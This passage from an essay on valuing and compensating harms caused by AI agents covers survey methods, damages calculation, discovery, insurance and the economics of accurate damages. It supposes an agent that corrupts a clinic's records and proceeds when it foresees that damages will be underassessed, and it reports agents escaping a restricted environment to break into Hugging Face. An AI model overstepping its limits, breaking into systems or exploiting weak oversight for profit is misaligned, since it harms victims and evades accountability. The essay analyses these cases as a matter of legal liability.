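Someone who would pay $49 counts as $10, so the true mean is at least $37. Testing more prices tightens the bound. If the researchers had also tried $75 and 35% had voted yes, the estimate would rise to $40.75, although each price would then have fewer respondents and a noisier result. But the true mean could be below $37 if people vote for taxes they would actually refuse to pay.

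Finally, the researchers multiply the average by the number of people or households that the injury affects.

### The Exxon Valdez survey

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and released 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. The state, preparing to sue, paid for a survey that became the reference point for contingent valuation. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months developing the questionnaire with focus groups and four pilot surveys, as they describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the United States and questioned 1,043 people, a response rate of 75.2%.

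Interviewers spent almost half of the 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. Two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax. The plan won 67% of the vote at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Applying the calculation above to these votes gives a lower-bound mean of about $53. More than three quarters of that mean comes from the third of respondents who accepted the highest price.

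The interviewers also asked each person about a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no. This reduces the statistical error but probably lowers the estimate, because someone who has just accepted $30 may suspect that a government now asking for $60 would waste the difference. Using both votes, Carson and colleagues estimated a lower-bound mean of $53.60. They also fitted a smooth curve to the same votes, allowing for a separate group of people who would pay nothing, and the resulting value depends a good deal on which statistic is used.

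| Figure used for each household | Amount | Total for 90.8 million households |
|---|---|---|
| Median | about $30 | $2.8 billion |
| Turnbull lower-bound mean | $53.60 | $4.87 billion |
| Mean of the fitted curve | $79.20 | $7.19 billion |

The team's original report to Alaska's attorney general, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (1992), used the median household's willingness to pay. A median is hard to attack in court because a few very large answers barely move it. But the total a population would pay is the mean times the number of households, and the median doesn't reflect how much more the most affected people would pay. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in natural resource damages and restitution, after spending over $2 billion on response and restoration.

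A valuer can't tell from these figures what a particular household lost. The team's statistical model predicted sums from under $1 to $421, depending on a person's characteristics and beliefs. Households didn't receive the money, because US rules require the government to spend such damages on restoring the injured resources or acquiring similar ones. That seems reasonable for a public coastline, but it can't guarantee that everyone who cared about the coastline ends up no worse off.

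### Rules that lean towards low figures

Exxon sponsored a conference volume that contained much of the early criticism of these surveys. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing rules for damages after oil spills, then asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether the method could be trusted. The panel concluded in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) that careful surveys could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process".

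The panel said that researchers should draw a random sample, interview people in person and put the question as a yes-or-no vote. They should describe the programme accurately, remind respondents forcefully of undamaged substitutes and other uses for their money, allow them to decline to vote, and ask why they voted as they did. The panel placed the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would judge findings unreliable if many people refused to take part or misunderstood the task, or if answers varied too little with the size of the injury.

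The panel agreed that willingness to accept (WTA) is the correct measure for damage that has already happened, but it recommended asking about willingness to pay (WTP) because it feared unrealistically high answers to WTA questions. It called WTP "the conservative choice". Carson and colleagues chose WTP for a more practical reason. People don't believe they own a right to sell a public resource, so they find it implausible that anyone would ask their price for it. The team tried to limit the error from using WTP in place of WTA by having people value the spill on its own. In a series of payments, people offer less for each later item because they have less money left, so the first WTP comes closest to WTA.

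With willingness to accept (WTA), by contrast, each further loss in a series requires more compensation than it would alone. If an agent repeatedly harms the same people, a valuer who prices each incident as if it were the victim's only one could therefore understate the total.

The panel also wanted researchers to choose the option that tends to underestimate WTP whenever a design choice was ambiguous. The Exxon Valdez team had already done this by counting "not sure" as a no and showing no photographs of oiled birds. These choices make sense for a plaintiff whose opponent will attack any exaggeration, but they fit badly with the no-one-worse-off constraint, which forbids underpayment.

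The panel argued in its defence that hypothetical questions tend to inflate answers, so a cautious design might offset the inflation "or even over-correct" it. Nobody has established that the two errors cancel. Even if they did, the survey would accurately estimate willingness to pay (WTP), not willingness to accept (WTA).

*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) aims to provide more comprehensive guidelines than the panel's, drawing on the two decades of research since. It covers contingent valuation and choice experiments, in which respondents pick among options that differ in several features. It separates practices with enough evidence to recommend them from practices that remain uncertain. A court or regulator can use that distinction to judge how much of a survey's design rests on convention.

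### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The strongest evidence against contingent valuation is that the amount people say they would pay barely changes with the size of the injury. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. On average, people offered as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000. Daniel Kahneman had earlier found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region.

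Critics concluded that respondents were paying for a "warm glow", the pleasure of having supported a good cause. If so, the sum is a poor measure of how much they value the birds. Arrow and colleagues accepted that each extra bird might be worth less than the one before, and that this could explain some decline, but not why people would pay a substantial sum for the first 2,000 birds and nothing for the next 198,000.

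The other reply is that the question was poor. Respondents read that 2,000 birds were "much less than 1%" of the population and that 200,000 were "about 2%", and they may have regarded both as negligible. The panel conceded that this was possible but still thought the result raised serious questions. This reply should also trouble defenders of the method, because if one phrase about percentages can lead respondents to disregard a hundredfold difference in deaths, whoever writes the description has a great deal of power over the price.

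The largest later test followed the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (Bishop et al., 2017) reports 3,656 interviews with American adults and a response rate of 48%. The US Department of Commerce first wrote to respondents to tell them that the study mattered for policy. Respondents were then told that another spill would occur within 15 years unless the government paid for a prevention programme. Each voted for or against a one-off tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435.

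Each person read one of two descriptions of the injuries, assigned at random. The shorter one covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The longer one added harm to bottlenose dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. Support fell as the tax rose under both descriptions, but at every tax level it was higher among people who had read the longer one. The lower-bound mean was $136 for the shorter list and $153 for the longer one.

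This result is much better than the bird study's, and formal tests supported the pattern in the votes. Under economic theory, people who care about the Gulf should pay more to prevent more damage, but the theory doesn't determine how much more, and a critic may find a 12.5% increase rather small for so many additional animals. The increase is also imprecise, since the $17 difference has a standard error of about $9 if the two groups are independent. The survey is therefore good evidence that people noticed the extra injuries, but weaker evidence that they priced them correctly.

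### Votes that cost nothing

A respondent who votes for a tax in an interview doesn't have to pay it. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, and MARBEFES (2026), a guide to valuation methods, still calls it the main disadvantage of such surveys.

The 1993 panel reviewed several attempts to measure the gap between what people say in surveys and what they do with real money. In Norway, researchers asked people what they would pay to join an environmental organisation and later invited some of them to join. People said they would pay significantly more than they did. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers and asked another group for actual donations. More people said yes to the hypothetical request, but those who gave real money gave about as much as the others said they would. A survey about strawberries overestimated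 the quantity that people would buy at a given price by as much as 50%.

These results agree in direction, but a valuer can't divide every survey figure by 1.5. The strawberry error concerns quantities of a familiar food, and the panel thought the survey rather casual. Donations are a doubtful benchmark too. A person who values the rivers may keep her money and hope that others give, so real donations can fall short of what the rivers are worth to her. Nobody can avoid a tax this way, which is one reason the oil-spill surveys used one. The panel suggested a better test, in which researchers survey people before a real referendum on a public project and compare the results. It warned that the gap between stated intentions and actual votes can be very large.

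People may also answer each survey as if it were the only one. The panel doubted that an average household would pay $50, or even $5, for every environmental programme that researchers could invent, because the total might exceed its income. The Exxon Valdez respondents seemed to keep their budgets in mind, as only three of the 1,043 voted for a sum above 2% of their income. But they were voting on a single programme, so a valuer can't tell from their answers what they would have paid after ten such interviews.

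Protest answers cause errors in the opposite direction. About 18% of the Exxon Valdez respondents objected without prompting that Exxon or the oil industry should pay for the ships. They agreed to pay much less than similar people who did not object. When Carson and colleagues adjusted for this, their estimate of median willingness to pay rose from $30 to $37.

Researchers could drop protesters from the sample, but the panel warned that repeated exclusions leave a group of interested near-experts who no longer represent the public. Counting protesters as "no" votes instead treats a claim about who should pay as evidence that the person lost little. For compensation, this is quite a serious mistake, because someone who says that the polluter should pay is asserting the entitlement that the no-one-worse-off constraint starts from. In a willingness-to-pay survey, she can only express that claim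 by giving an answer that makes her appear not to care about the loss.

### Hausman's case for giving surveys no weight

In 2012 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published three articles on the method. The economist Jayson Lusk described the articles by Richard Carson and by Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao as generally in favour of it (*How reliable are surveys of public opinion and preference*, 2012). The third was by Jerry Hausman of MIT, who had criticised the method since the Exxon Valdez dispute.

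Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that two decades of research had not solved the survey method's main problems, including hypothetical bias. He thought the answers' insensitivity to the size of the injury was the hardest problem to fix, because respondents often have no stable preferences to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". He concluded that contingent valuation studies should have "zero weight" in public decisions until researchers solve these problems.

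 He preferred other routes, such as having trustees work out what it would cost to restore the environment.

Carson's side replied that leaving passive use out amounts to pricing it at zero. Hausman and two co-authors had put the direct loss from missed recreation in Prince William Sound at $4 million, while Carson's survey put lost passive use at nearly $3 billion. Carson and colleagues had argued earlier that if only the first figure counts, a company can harm remote places at little cost to itself. They also doubted that restoration avoids the problem. When an ecosystem takes years to recover, someone must decide how much extra habitat makes up for the lost years, and that depends on how much the public valued those years. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to Hausman, made the more modest claim that the debate was still open and dismissing the method was unwarranted.

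Hausman's criticism is strongest against the exact size of a survey's total. The Deepwater Horizon results rebut the charge that people ignore the extent of an injury, but they can't establish that $153 is right and $300 is wrong. His remedy works less well for the harms an agent may cause to private individuals. Trustees can estimate the cost of restoring a marsh, but no amount of spending makes a leaked medical history secret again. If a valuer disregards surveys for such a loss and has no substitute, the victim receives nothing for that part of her harm.

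### Harms too small for a survey

Surveys of this quality require long personal interviews, so the 1993 panel expected them to be used only after relatively major spills, where the damage would justify the cost. Many of the harms an agent causes will be far smaller, and few valuers would commission a thousand interviews to price a data leak from one clinic.

To spread the cost, Arrow and colleagues proposed that the government commission careful valuations of a few reference spills of different sizes. After a new spill, interviewers would ask whether people would pay more or less to prevent it than to prevent "Standard Spill A". Market researchers had found that surveys measure relative demand better than absolute demand, so these comparisons should be more reliable as well as cheaper. A regulator could do the same for agents by valuing a few standard harms, such as the exposure of a year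 of private messages, and placing each new case between them.

Language models could play thousands of survey respondents for very little money. A valuer would first need to know that the models' votes match those of real people at each price and for injuries of different sizes. A model that matches the average could still miss the people with the largest losses. The famous surveys make poor tests because their results may have been in the model's training data. A fairer test would use a new survey with unpublished results. Even a model that matched perfectly would only reproduce what people say in response to a given description.

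### What the description leaves out

The Deepwater Horizon survey gives an unusually direct measure of how much a missing fact can lower a valuation. The shorter description listed injuries that scientists knew about early in the assessment, and the longer one added injuries found in later studies. Across 112.6 million households, the shorter description yields about $15.3 billion and the longer one $17.2 billion. If the researchers had finished before the later studies, their total would have been $1.9 billion lower, and they could not have detected the error from the answers.

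Suppose the clinic's 5,000 patients are also victims, and a valuer surveys them about a four-day outage. They vote as in the first example, which gives $37 each and $185,000 in total. The agent knows that it also corrupted their records. If the patients had known this, 80% would have voted yes at $10, 70% at $50 and 50% at $100. The lower-bound mean would have been $61 and the total $305,000. The $120,000 difference is M − D, the part of the shortfall that comes from non-disclosure.

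The difference between two such totals can understate the harm that the omission concealed. If people respond to an injury as they did in the bird study, an operator that hides 198,000 of 200,000 deaths doesn't change the survey's result. The concealment would then appear harmless because the survey failed to measure most of the harm.

An operator may only need to leave a fact in doubt rather than hide it completely. When the Exxon Valdez team wrote its description, scientists were still unsure how extensive some injuries were. To reduce the risk of losing in court, the team included only injuries of which scientists were reasonably certain by autumn 1990, and it used the conservative end of any range. An injury still in doubt therefore added nothing to the price. Under the same practice, an operator benefits whenever its agent's records are too incomplete to establish what happened.

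Respondents can sometimes fill gaps in what they are told with their own suspicions. In the Exxon Valdez survey, about half expected a future spill to do more or less damage than the interviewer had described, and those who expected more damage were willing to pay more. But suspicion is a poor substitute for disclosure, because people who know nothing about the particular case will suspect an honest operator as readily as a dishonest one.

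Good survey designers also try to remove such suspicions. In early tests, some respondents assumed that the oil had harmed species for which nobody had reported any deaths, so the team added three of those species to its list with a zero beside each. This makes the answers more accurate if the record is complete, but it makes respondents more likely to accept a false account if someone has withheld part of the record.

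The same problem affects the number of victims. For the oil spills, researchers could multiply the loss per household by the number of households their samples represented, because anyone might care about a damaged coast. After a leak of private files, the number of victims depends on whose files the agent opened, and its logs may be the only record. If the valuer counts 5,000 patients when there were 20,000, a loss of $37 each comes to $185,000 instead of $740,000, and the 15,000 uncounted patients receive nothing.

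## How damages experts arrive at a figure

The clinic's accounts show what a normal day brings in, so it can price four days of lost bookings without a survey. If it sued, it would probably hire a damages expert, usually an economist or an accountant, to calculate its claim from those accounts. Allen, Brain and Lacerda's *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages* (2025) sets out the standard method for American judges. It is a chapter of the current, fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook to help judges weigh scientific and statistical evidence.

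### From a harmful act to a sum

In most cases, damages are the difference between two positions:

damages = victim's position in the but-for world − victim's actual position.

The expert must first identify exactly which act caused the harm. In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), an expert for cable television subscribers estimated the combined effect of four alleged kinds of harm to competition. The courts accepted only one of the four, and the US Supreme Court rejected the model because it could not isolate the effect of that one.

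AI agents make this step harder, since a single run can contain hundreds of actions, only some of them wrongful. Allen and colleagues point out that with ten challenged acts, an expert would need more than 1,000 studies to cover every combination that a court might find unlawful. The damages for individual acts also may not sum to the damages for all of them together. Suppose the agent shut down the booking service and also deleted a file needed to run it, and either act alone would have caused the four-day outage. Together they caused the clinic's whole loss. But if a court finds the shutdown lawful, damages for the deletion are zero, because the outage would have happened anyway.

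Next, the expert describes the but-for world, replacing the defendant's wrongful conduct with proper conduct. The two sides often disagree about what proper conduct would have been. The clinic will say that the agent should have left its system alone. The operator may say that the agent would otherwise have made an authorised change with a one-day outage, so the operator owes damages for only three of the four days. Allen and colleagues warn against hindsight, because what a defendant would have done depends on what it knew at the time. Most of the evidence of what an agent knew belongs to the operator.

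The expert then measures what actually happened and excludes any loss the act did not cause. In one of the guide's examples, a mining company's shares fall by 30% on the day it both admits overstating its reserves and reports the collapse of its largest mine. An expert has to separate the effect of the admission from that of the collapse. If a storm closed the roads on the second day of the clinic's outage, the clinic can't claim for appointments that patients would have missed anyway.

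The expert subtracts from the lost income any costs that the victim saved because of the harm, such as supplies it didn't use. Victims also have a duty to mitigate, which means they can't recover losses they could reasonably have avoided. A clinic that could easily have taken bookings by telephone but chose not to would lose part of its claim.

Losses that fall in the future count for less today. At a discount rate r, a loss of S in n years has a present value of

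S / (1 + r)ⁿ,

so at 10%, a loss of $105 next year counts as about $95 now. The rate combines the return on safe government debt with a premium for risk, and experts argue mostly about the premium. One common model multiplies the average premium for the whole stock market by the investment's sensitivity to that market. If these are 6% and 1.5, and government debt pays 2%, the rate is 11%. Past losses earn interest instead. At 7%, a $100 loss from five years ago becomes $135 with simple interest or about $140 with compound interest, although the law sometimes allows no interest at all.

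International arbitrators have a similar goal. In *Damages in International Arbitration Under Complex Long-Term Contracts*, Wöss, Rivera and colleagues (2014) treat the recovery of future losses as consistent with a principle of full compensation.

### Profits, replacements and market prices

Experts have three common ways to put a value on the two positions, and each suits a different kind of loss.

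Lost profits are a suitable measure for a business that expects to keep running. The main dispute is usually over which costs the business avoided. A clinic that closes for four days still owes its full rent, but over a year it could move somewhere smaller, so a cost that is fixed in the short run may be avoidable later. A new business has no past profits to project from, and some courts limit its damages for that reason. Lost profits also leave out harm that doesn't appear in the business's accounts, such as a patient's distress.

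Repair or replacement cost is a suitable measure when the damaged thing can be restored, but it can be higher or lower than the loss. Allen and colleagues describe a builder who learns that a contractor used cheaper materials than promised. Replacing them would cost $100,000, but the builder sells the house by taking $50,000 off the price, so the replacement cost is twice his loss. A family that had planned to live in the house might have a better claim to the $100,000. Repair bills can also be lower than the loss, because they omit the time the owner spent without the thing and anything the repair did not restore.

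Market value works for a destroyed cargo of wheat, unless the cargo was so large that its loss raised the price. It works less well when buyers know less than sellers. In another of the guide's examples, a defective tyre destroys a Boeing 737. Planes of similar age sell for $23 million, but the airline's expert explains that airlines keep their good planes and sell the defective ones. After adjusting for this, she values the lost plane at $42 million. According to the guide, the adjustment is acceptable in principle but hard to carry out.

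Using an average can also produce the wrong figure. Suppose a petrol station loses 700,000 gallons of yearly sales to a new competitor, and two experts value the loss for a dispute. One multiplies the lost gallons by the average value of a gallon of sales, $0.26, and reaches $182,000. The other calculates that each gallon lost at the station's normal volume reduces the station's value by $0.47, because rent and other fixed costs stay the same, and reaches $329,000. Allen and colleagues consider the second method conceptually correct.

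An expert has to avoid counting the same loss twice when combining these measures. The market value of a business already reflects the profits that buyers expect from it, so a victim can't claim both for the same years.

Courts sometimes award the defendant's gain instead, which is called restitution. In the clinic's case, that would be the operator's $120,000 profit. If the agent corrupted the records, this award would fall $60,000 short of the clinic's loss.

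### The clinic's visible loss

The clinic normally takes in $5,000 a day. Patients never rebooked 80% of the appointments that the outage cancelled. The clinic keeps 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the costs that vary with the number of patients. It paid a contractor $8,000 to restore the booking service.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the but-for world | 4 days × $5,000 | $20,000 |
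| Appointments that patients rebooked | 20% of $20,000 | −$4,000 |
| Costs the clinic avoided | 25% of $16,000 | −$4,000 |
| Lost profit | | $12,000 |
| Restoration of the booking service | | $8,000 |
| Total | | $20,000 |

The operator's expert might argue that the clinic could have sent hourly staff home, which would have reduced the margin to 60% and the total to $17,600. The clinic's expert might reply that the clinic was fully booked, so each patient who rebooked took a slot that another patient would have paid for. In that case the clinic recovered nothing, and the total rises to $23,000. Ordinary disagreements like these change the result by a few thousand dollars.

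If the agent also corrupted the patient records, the same method gives a much larger figure. Suppose the clinic has to spend $60,000 now to rebuild its files. Patients who find errors in their records then leave, and the clinic loses $55,000 in profit after one year and $60,500 after two. At a discount rate of 10%, each of these two losses is worth $50,000 today. The extra loss is therefore $160,000, which brings the total to $180,000.

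An expert who knew about the corruption could easily do this calculation, but one who sees only the outage would arrive at $20,000 without making a mistake. The contractor's invoice is genuine and covers the work done, which was to restart a service. Nobody asked the contractor to check the contents of the files, so the clinic bears the remaining $160,000.

To check data for errors, Allen and colleagues recommend comparing a sample of entries with their source documents. If the agent corrupted 2% of the records at random, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one bad record (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. But the clinic needs clean copies of the records for the comparison, and someone has to suspect a problem before paying for the check.

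Another standard remedy for missing data is to scale up the damages. If 10% of transactions are missing at random, the expert can divide the calculated damages by 0.9. Allen and colleagues caution that data are seldom missing at random, and that a missing 1% of transactions could account for a third of all sales. Scaling up is even less suitable when an operator has withheld facts, because it has most reason to withhold those that would add most to the damages.

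### Getting the figure past a judge

An American judge decides whether a jury may hear the expert. Under the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side presenting the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Allen and colleagues quote the older wording, which did not state this burden of proof.

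The rule's modern form dates from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about a morning sickness drug. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), judges had previously looked mainly at whether other scientists accepted a method. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to assess reliability themselves. They could consider whether the method had been tested and peer reviewed, how often it gave wrong results, what standards controlled its use, and how widely scientists accepted it.

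The court also said that cross-examination was the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible evidence". Some readers wrongly took this to mean that judges should admit shaky testimony and let the jury decide whether it is reliable. According to *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), a committee spent six years on the 2023 amendment, which makes clear that the judge must decide whether testimony is reliable before admitting it.

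The clinic's $20,000 should pass easily because it comes from a familiar method and from accounts that the clinic keeps in the normal course of business. Allen and colleagues rank such accounts third among eleven kinds of data, and they rank a company's own damages study for litigation last. Experts tend to favour whoever hires them, and cross-examination can expose some of this bias.

An expert who suspected corruption but could not see the agent's records would have a harder time. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "simply too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. A judge can therefore exclude a speculative claim about hidden damage, but has no comparable way to notice that a well-supported claim is too small. Although each rule is sensible in itself, together they favour the party that holds the undisclosed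 facts.

Victims can recover only losses that they prove with reasonable certainty, and this requirement has a similar effect. Courts usually apply it more strictly to whether any damage occurred than to its amount. Allen and colleagues show how this departs from economics, using the example of a company that loses the chance to launch a drug. Approval would have brought a profit of $2 billion, and rejection a loss of $1 billion. If approval was 90% likely, a court might treat it as certain and award $2 billion, although the expected value was $1.7 billion. If approval was 40% likely, the court might award nothing, although the expected value was $200 million.

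The clinic has the same difficulty proving what happened to its files. An economist would put its loss at the average, $100,000, but a court that requires proof that this particular clinic's files were corrupted would award $20,000. If no clinic can prove that, operators pay a fifth of the total loss their agents cause.

### What discovery would have to cover

The main remedy in American courts is discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other. If an AI agent caused the harm, the clinic's expert would need several kinds of records.

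| Record | What the expert could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Action log, with every command, file change and time | Which records the agent altered, and whose they were |
| Prompts, tool outputs and messages from other agents | What the operator authorised, and so what belongs in the but-for world |
| Model version, settings and permissions | What the agent was able to do, and whether the same version caused earlier incidents |
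| Forecasts of loss, made before or after the act | Which harms the agent expected, and where to look for them |
| Copies of the affected files from before the act | How the files differ from what they should contain |

The expert can't replace a missing action log by running the agent again, because an agent built on a language model may behave differently when given the same prompt twice. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists this instability among the known flaws of such agents. A second run might leave the patient records untouched even though the first one corrupted them. The paper also describes systems in which one agent passes work to several others. In such a system, a request for the logs of only the agent that touched the clinic's files could miss the instruction that caused the damage. The operator, the model's developer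 and the company hosting the system may each hold part of the record.

A forecast would be especially useful because it is a written record of the agent's estimate E. If the agent noted before acting that its change could corrupt patient files, the expert would know what to test. The note alone would not prove the loss. An expert who simply adopted the agent's figure would have to show that it came from a reliable method, and the operator could ask how often such forecasts had been correct.

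The forecast could also affect which losses count as foreseeable, depending on when the agent made it. Wöss and colleagues quote an international set of contract principles under which a party is liable only for harm that it foresaw, or could reasonably have foreseen, when it made the contract. Under some other legal rules, the test is what the party could foresee when it broke the contract. A warning that the agent wrote a minute before acting could help the clinic only under the second kind of rule. Courts would also have to decide whether an operator foresaw something that only its agent had written down.

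Discovery has limits that matter for small claims. A party receives only the records it asks for, and only if the other side has kept them. A clinic that knows about an outage will ask for records of the outage. American federal courts also require requests to be proportionate to the case, and they hear ordinary disputes between citizens of different states only when more than $75,000 is in dispute. A visible loss of $20,000 falls below that threshold, and many state courts restrict discovery in smaller cases. The clinic may therefore need evidence of a large loss before it can get the records that would prove it.

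Allen and colleagues note that when an opponent's data are unavailable, courts may make allowances for an expert who shows that the substitute data are reasonable. Some rules go further and resolve doubts about the missing evidence against whoever lost or withheld it.

### How lawyers and insurers classify these losses

Such questions became practical in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches by their own models. Lawyers who spoke to The Indian Express expected most civil claims to rest on negligence. Victims would then have to show that a company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and each incident makes it easier to argue that later harm was foreseeable.

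Gabison and Xian explain that if courts treat an agent as a product, its maker can be liable for some defects no matter how careful the maker was. If courts treat the agent as providing a service, they will ask whether the company deploying it chose and supervised it with reasonable care, and they may hold the company responsible for the agent's wrongs as they would for an employee's. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* also considers liability for abnormally dangerous activities and for public nuisance.

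American law on unauthorised computer access fits less well, because the main federal statute requires intent and no court has decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without human direction. In California, a company can no longer defend itself by blaming the AI system, but it can still argue that its own conduct did not cause the injury. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he doesn't plan to sue, so a court may never calculate damages for the best-known incident.

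Insurers divide the same losses according to who bought which policy. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British disputes law firm Stewarts, starts with the victim's own cyber insurance. These policies typically cover unauthorised access by a person or a program, and may pay for restoring data and for income lost while a business is interrupted. The clinic's $8,000 and $12,000 fit these two headings well, if its policy covers the cause of the outage.

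The operator's cover is less certain. According to Stewarts, an operator's cyber policy won't automatically cover its agent's attack on somebody else. Insurance for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the operator, and showing that an agent has "gone rogue" is unlikely to be enough. General liability policies may cover claims from strangers, but some insurers have begun to exclude anything involving AI. Many policies also exclude intentional acts, and nobody yet knows whether insurers will try to attribute an agent's apparently deliberate attack to the operator.

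The amount an insurer pays may also depend on how it counts events. Suppose the clinic's policy has a $10,000 deductible per event. If the insurer treats the outage as one event, it pays $10,000 of the $20,000 loss. If it treats each day as a separate event with a $5,000 loss, it pays nothing.

The victim's own insurance can fully cover the loss at no cost to the operator, unless the insurer recovers the money from the operator. Without that recovery, the clinic's own premiums would partly pay for meeting the no-one-worse-off constraint, and the operator would have no financial reason to restrain its agent.

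### Losses that the victim cannot recover

Victims cannot recover some losses even when everyone agrees the agent caused them. Courts exclude harm that is too remote, which often means harm the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen. If the clinic's outage delays a supplier's payment and the supplier then loses a contract of its own, the supplier will probably recover nothing from the operator. Stewarts notes that businesses further along a supply chain may have insurance for such losses, but only if their policies cover interruptions that begin at another company.

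In negligence cases, many American courts also refuse to compensate purely financial loss when the victim has no contract with the defendant and has suffered no injury or damage to property. A clinic that never dealt with the operator could therefore recover none of the $12,000 it claims in lost profits. Courts have disagreed about whether data count as property for such purposes.

It is also hard to claim damages for errors that have not yet hurt anyone. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), thousands of people had credit files that wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that people whose files TransUnion had not sent to anyone could not claim damages in federal court. A patient with a corrupted record that no doctor has yet relied on may be in a similar position.

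The duty to mitigate, which reduces a victim's damages if she delays after learning of the harm, is harder on victims who lack information than it first appears. The clinic can't lose damages for failing to avoid a harm it had no reason to suspect. But while the corruption stays hidden, the loss grows, because staff keep adding to the damaged files and newer backups replace the clean ones. If the operator had disclosed the corruption on the first day, the clinic might have restored everything cheaply. A victim who never learns of the harm receives nothing for the additional loss the delay caused.

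Each side in an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, and often its own experts. A clinic that spends $15,000 to recover its full $20,000 loss keeps only $5,000, so it is still $15,000 worse off, even if the outage caused no hidden damage.

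## How better information lets an agent pay too little

So far the clinic's outage has been an accident, valued afterwards. But an agent that can foresee a loss can also decide whether to cause it. The operator pays the assessed loss A, so an agent working for the operator's profit will compare the gain from an act with A. The true loss L matters to the agent only through its effect on A. If the agent can tell that A will be too low, it has a reason to go ahead.

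### When an average is as good as the exact figure

Kaplow and Shavell (1996) asked in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* what society gains when courts measure harm more exactly. Their answer depends on what the injurer knew before acting. In *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, Kaplow (2015) restates the argument by comparing two courts. One awards the average harm for that type of accident. The other spends more on experts and awards exactly what each victim lost. In this comparison, every harmful act reaches court, and injurers pay whether or not they were careless.

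A careless driver can't know whom he might hit or what that person earns. His expected payment is the average in both courts, though in the second he might pay more or less. The money spent on accuracy therefore doesn't change how he drives.

The same is true of the clinic if the agent cannot tell beforehand whether its change will corrupt the records. As before, the change gains the operator $120,000 and costs the clinic $20,000 or $180,000 with equal odds. At an average charge of $100,000, the operator keeps $20,000 every time. If the valuer charges the exact loss, the operator's expected profit, in thousands of dollars, is

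½ × (120 − 20) + ½ × (120 − 180) = 20.

The agent goes ahead under either rule, provided the operator can afford the occasional loss of $60,000.

### When the agent can tell the cases apart

Now let the agent see from its records whether the change will corrupt the files. The two rules no longer have the same effect.

| | Charge of $100,000 every time | Charge equal to the exact loss |
|---|---|---|
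| Operator's profit from a minor case | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Operator's profit from a serious case | $20,000 | −$60,000 |
| Cases in which the agent acts | Both | Minor only |
| Total gains minus total losses, per pair of cases | $40,000 | $100,000 |

With the average charge, total payments still match total losses, but every clinic with corrupted records receives $80,000 less than it lost, and the agent goes ahead with serious cases that destroy more value than they create. With the exact charge, it would not go ahead in those cases.

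An average charge can also stop acts that should happen. If the change were worth only $70,000 to the operator, the agent would refuse to make it even in the minor cases, where each change would produce a net gain of $50,000. Kaplow concludes that accuracy is worth most when it costs little, when harm varies a lot from case to case, and when many people's gains fall in the range where a different charge would change their decisions. In the clinic example, that range is $20,000 to $180,000.

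Foresight can also cost money. Suppose the agent has to run a test on a copy of the system to find out whether a change will corrupt the records. With the exact charge, the test raises the operator's expected profit from $20,000 to $50,000, because the agent can avoid the serious half of cases. The operator will pay up to $30,000 for the test, which is also its total value to everyone. With the average charge, the result wouldn't change the bill, so the operator has no reason to run the test even if it costs a dollar. Kaplow and Shavell claim, as the second benefit of accuracy, that it encourages uninformed injurers to learn about risks before they act. Such tests are probably far cheaper for an agent that can copy and search the files than for a driver who wants to know a stranger's salary, so the case for exact charges looks stronger for agents than for road accidents.

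Stein (2001) argues in *Of Two Wrongs That Make a Right* that only the information the defendant had before acting matters for deterrence, and that a court spends money inefficiently when it reconstructs the damage from information that emerged later. An agent's forecast from the minute before the change would therefore deserve more attention than a forensic report a year later. This holds only for deterrence, because the clinic needs $180,000 whether or not anyone foresaw the loss.

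### Whether an average can count as full compensation

Kaplow treats compensation separately from incentives and compares it to insurance. A risk-averse victim would rather receive a payment that matches her loss than the average payment every time, because money is worth more to her when she has lost more. Kaplow measures the value of accuracy to her by her risk premium, the most she would pay for that closer match. A court should weigh this value against the cost of accuracy.

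Suppose the clinic has $200,000 and its owner's wellbeing is the logarithm of that sum. An average payment leaves her with $280,000 after a minor case and $120,000 after a serious one. She would be just as content with a guaranteed $183,300, so her risk premium is about $16,700. If an insurer covers her losses and takes over her claim, the premium disappears, and she no longer cares whether the court gets the figure right.

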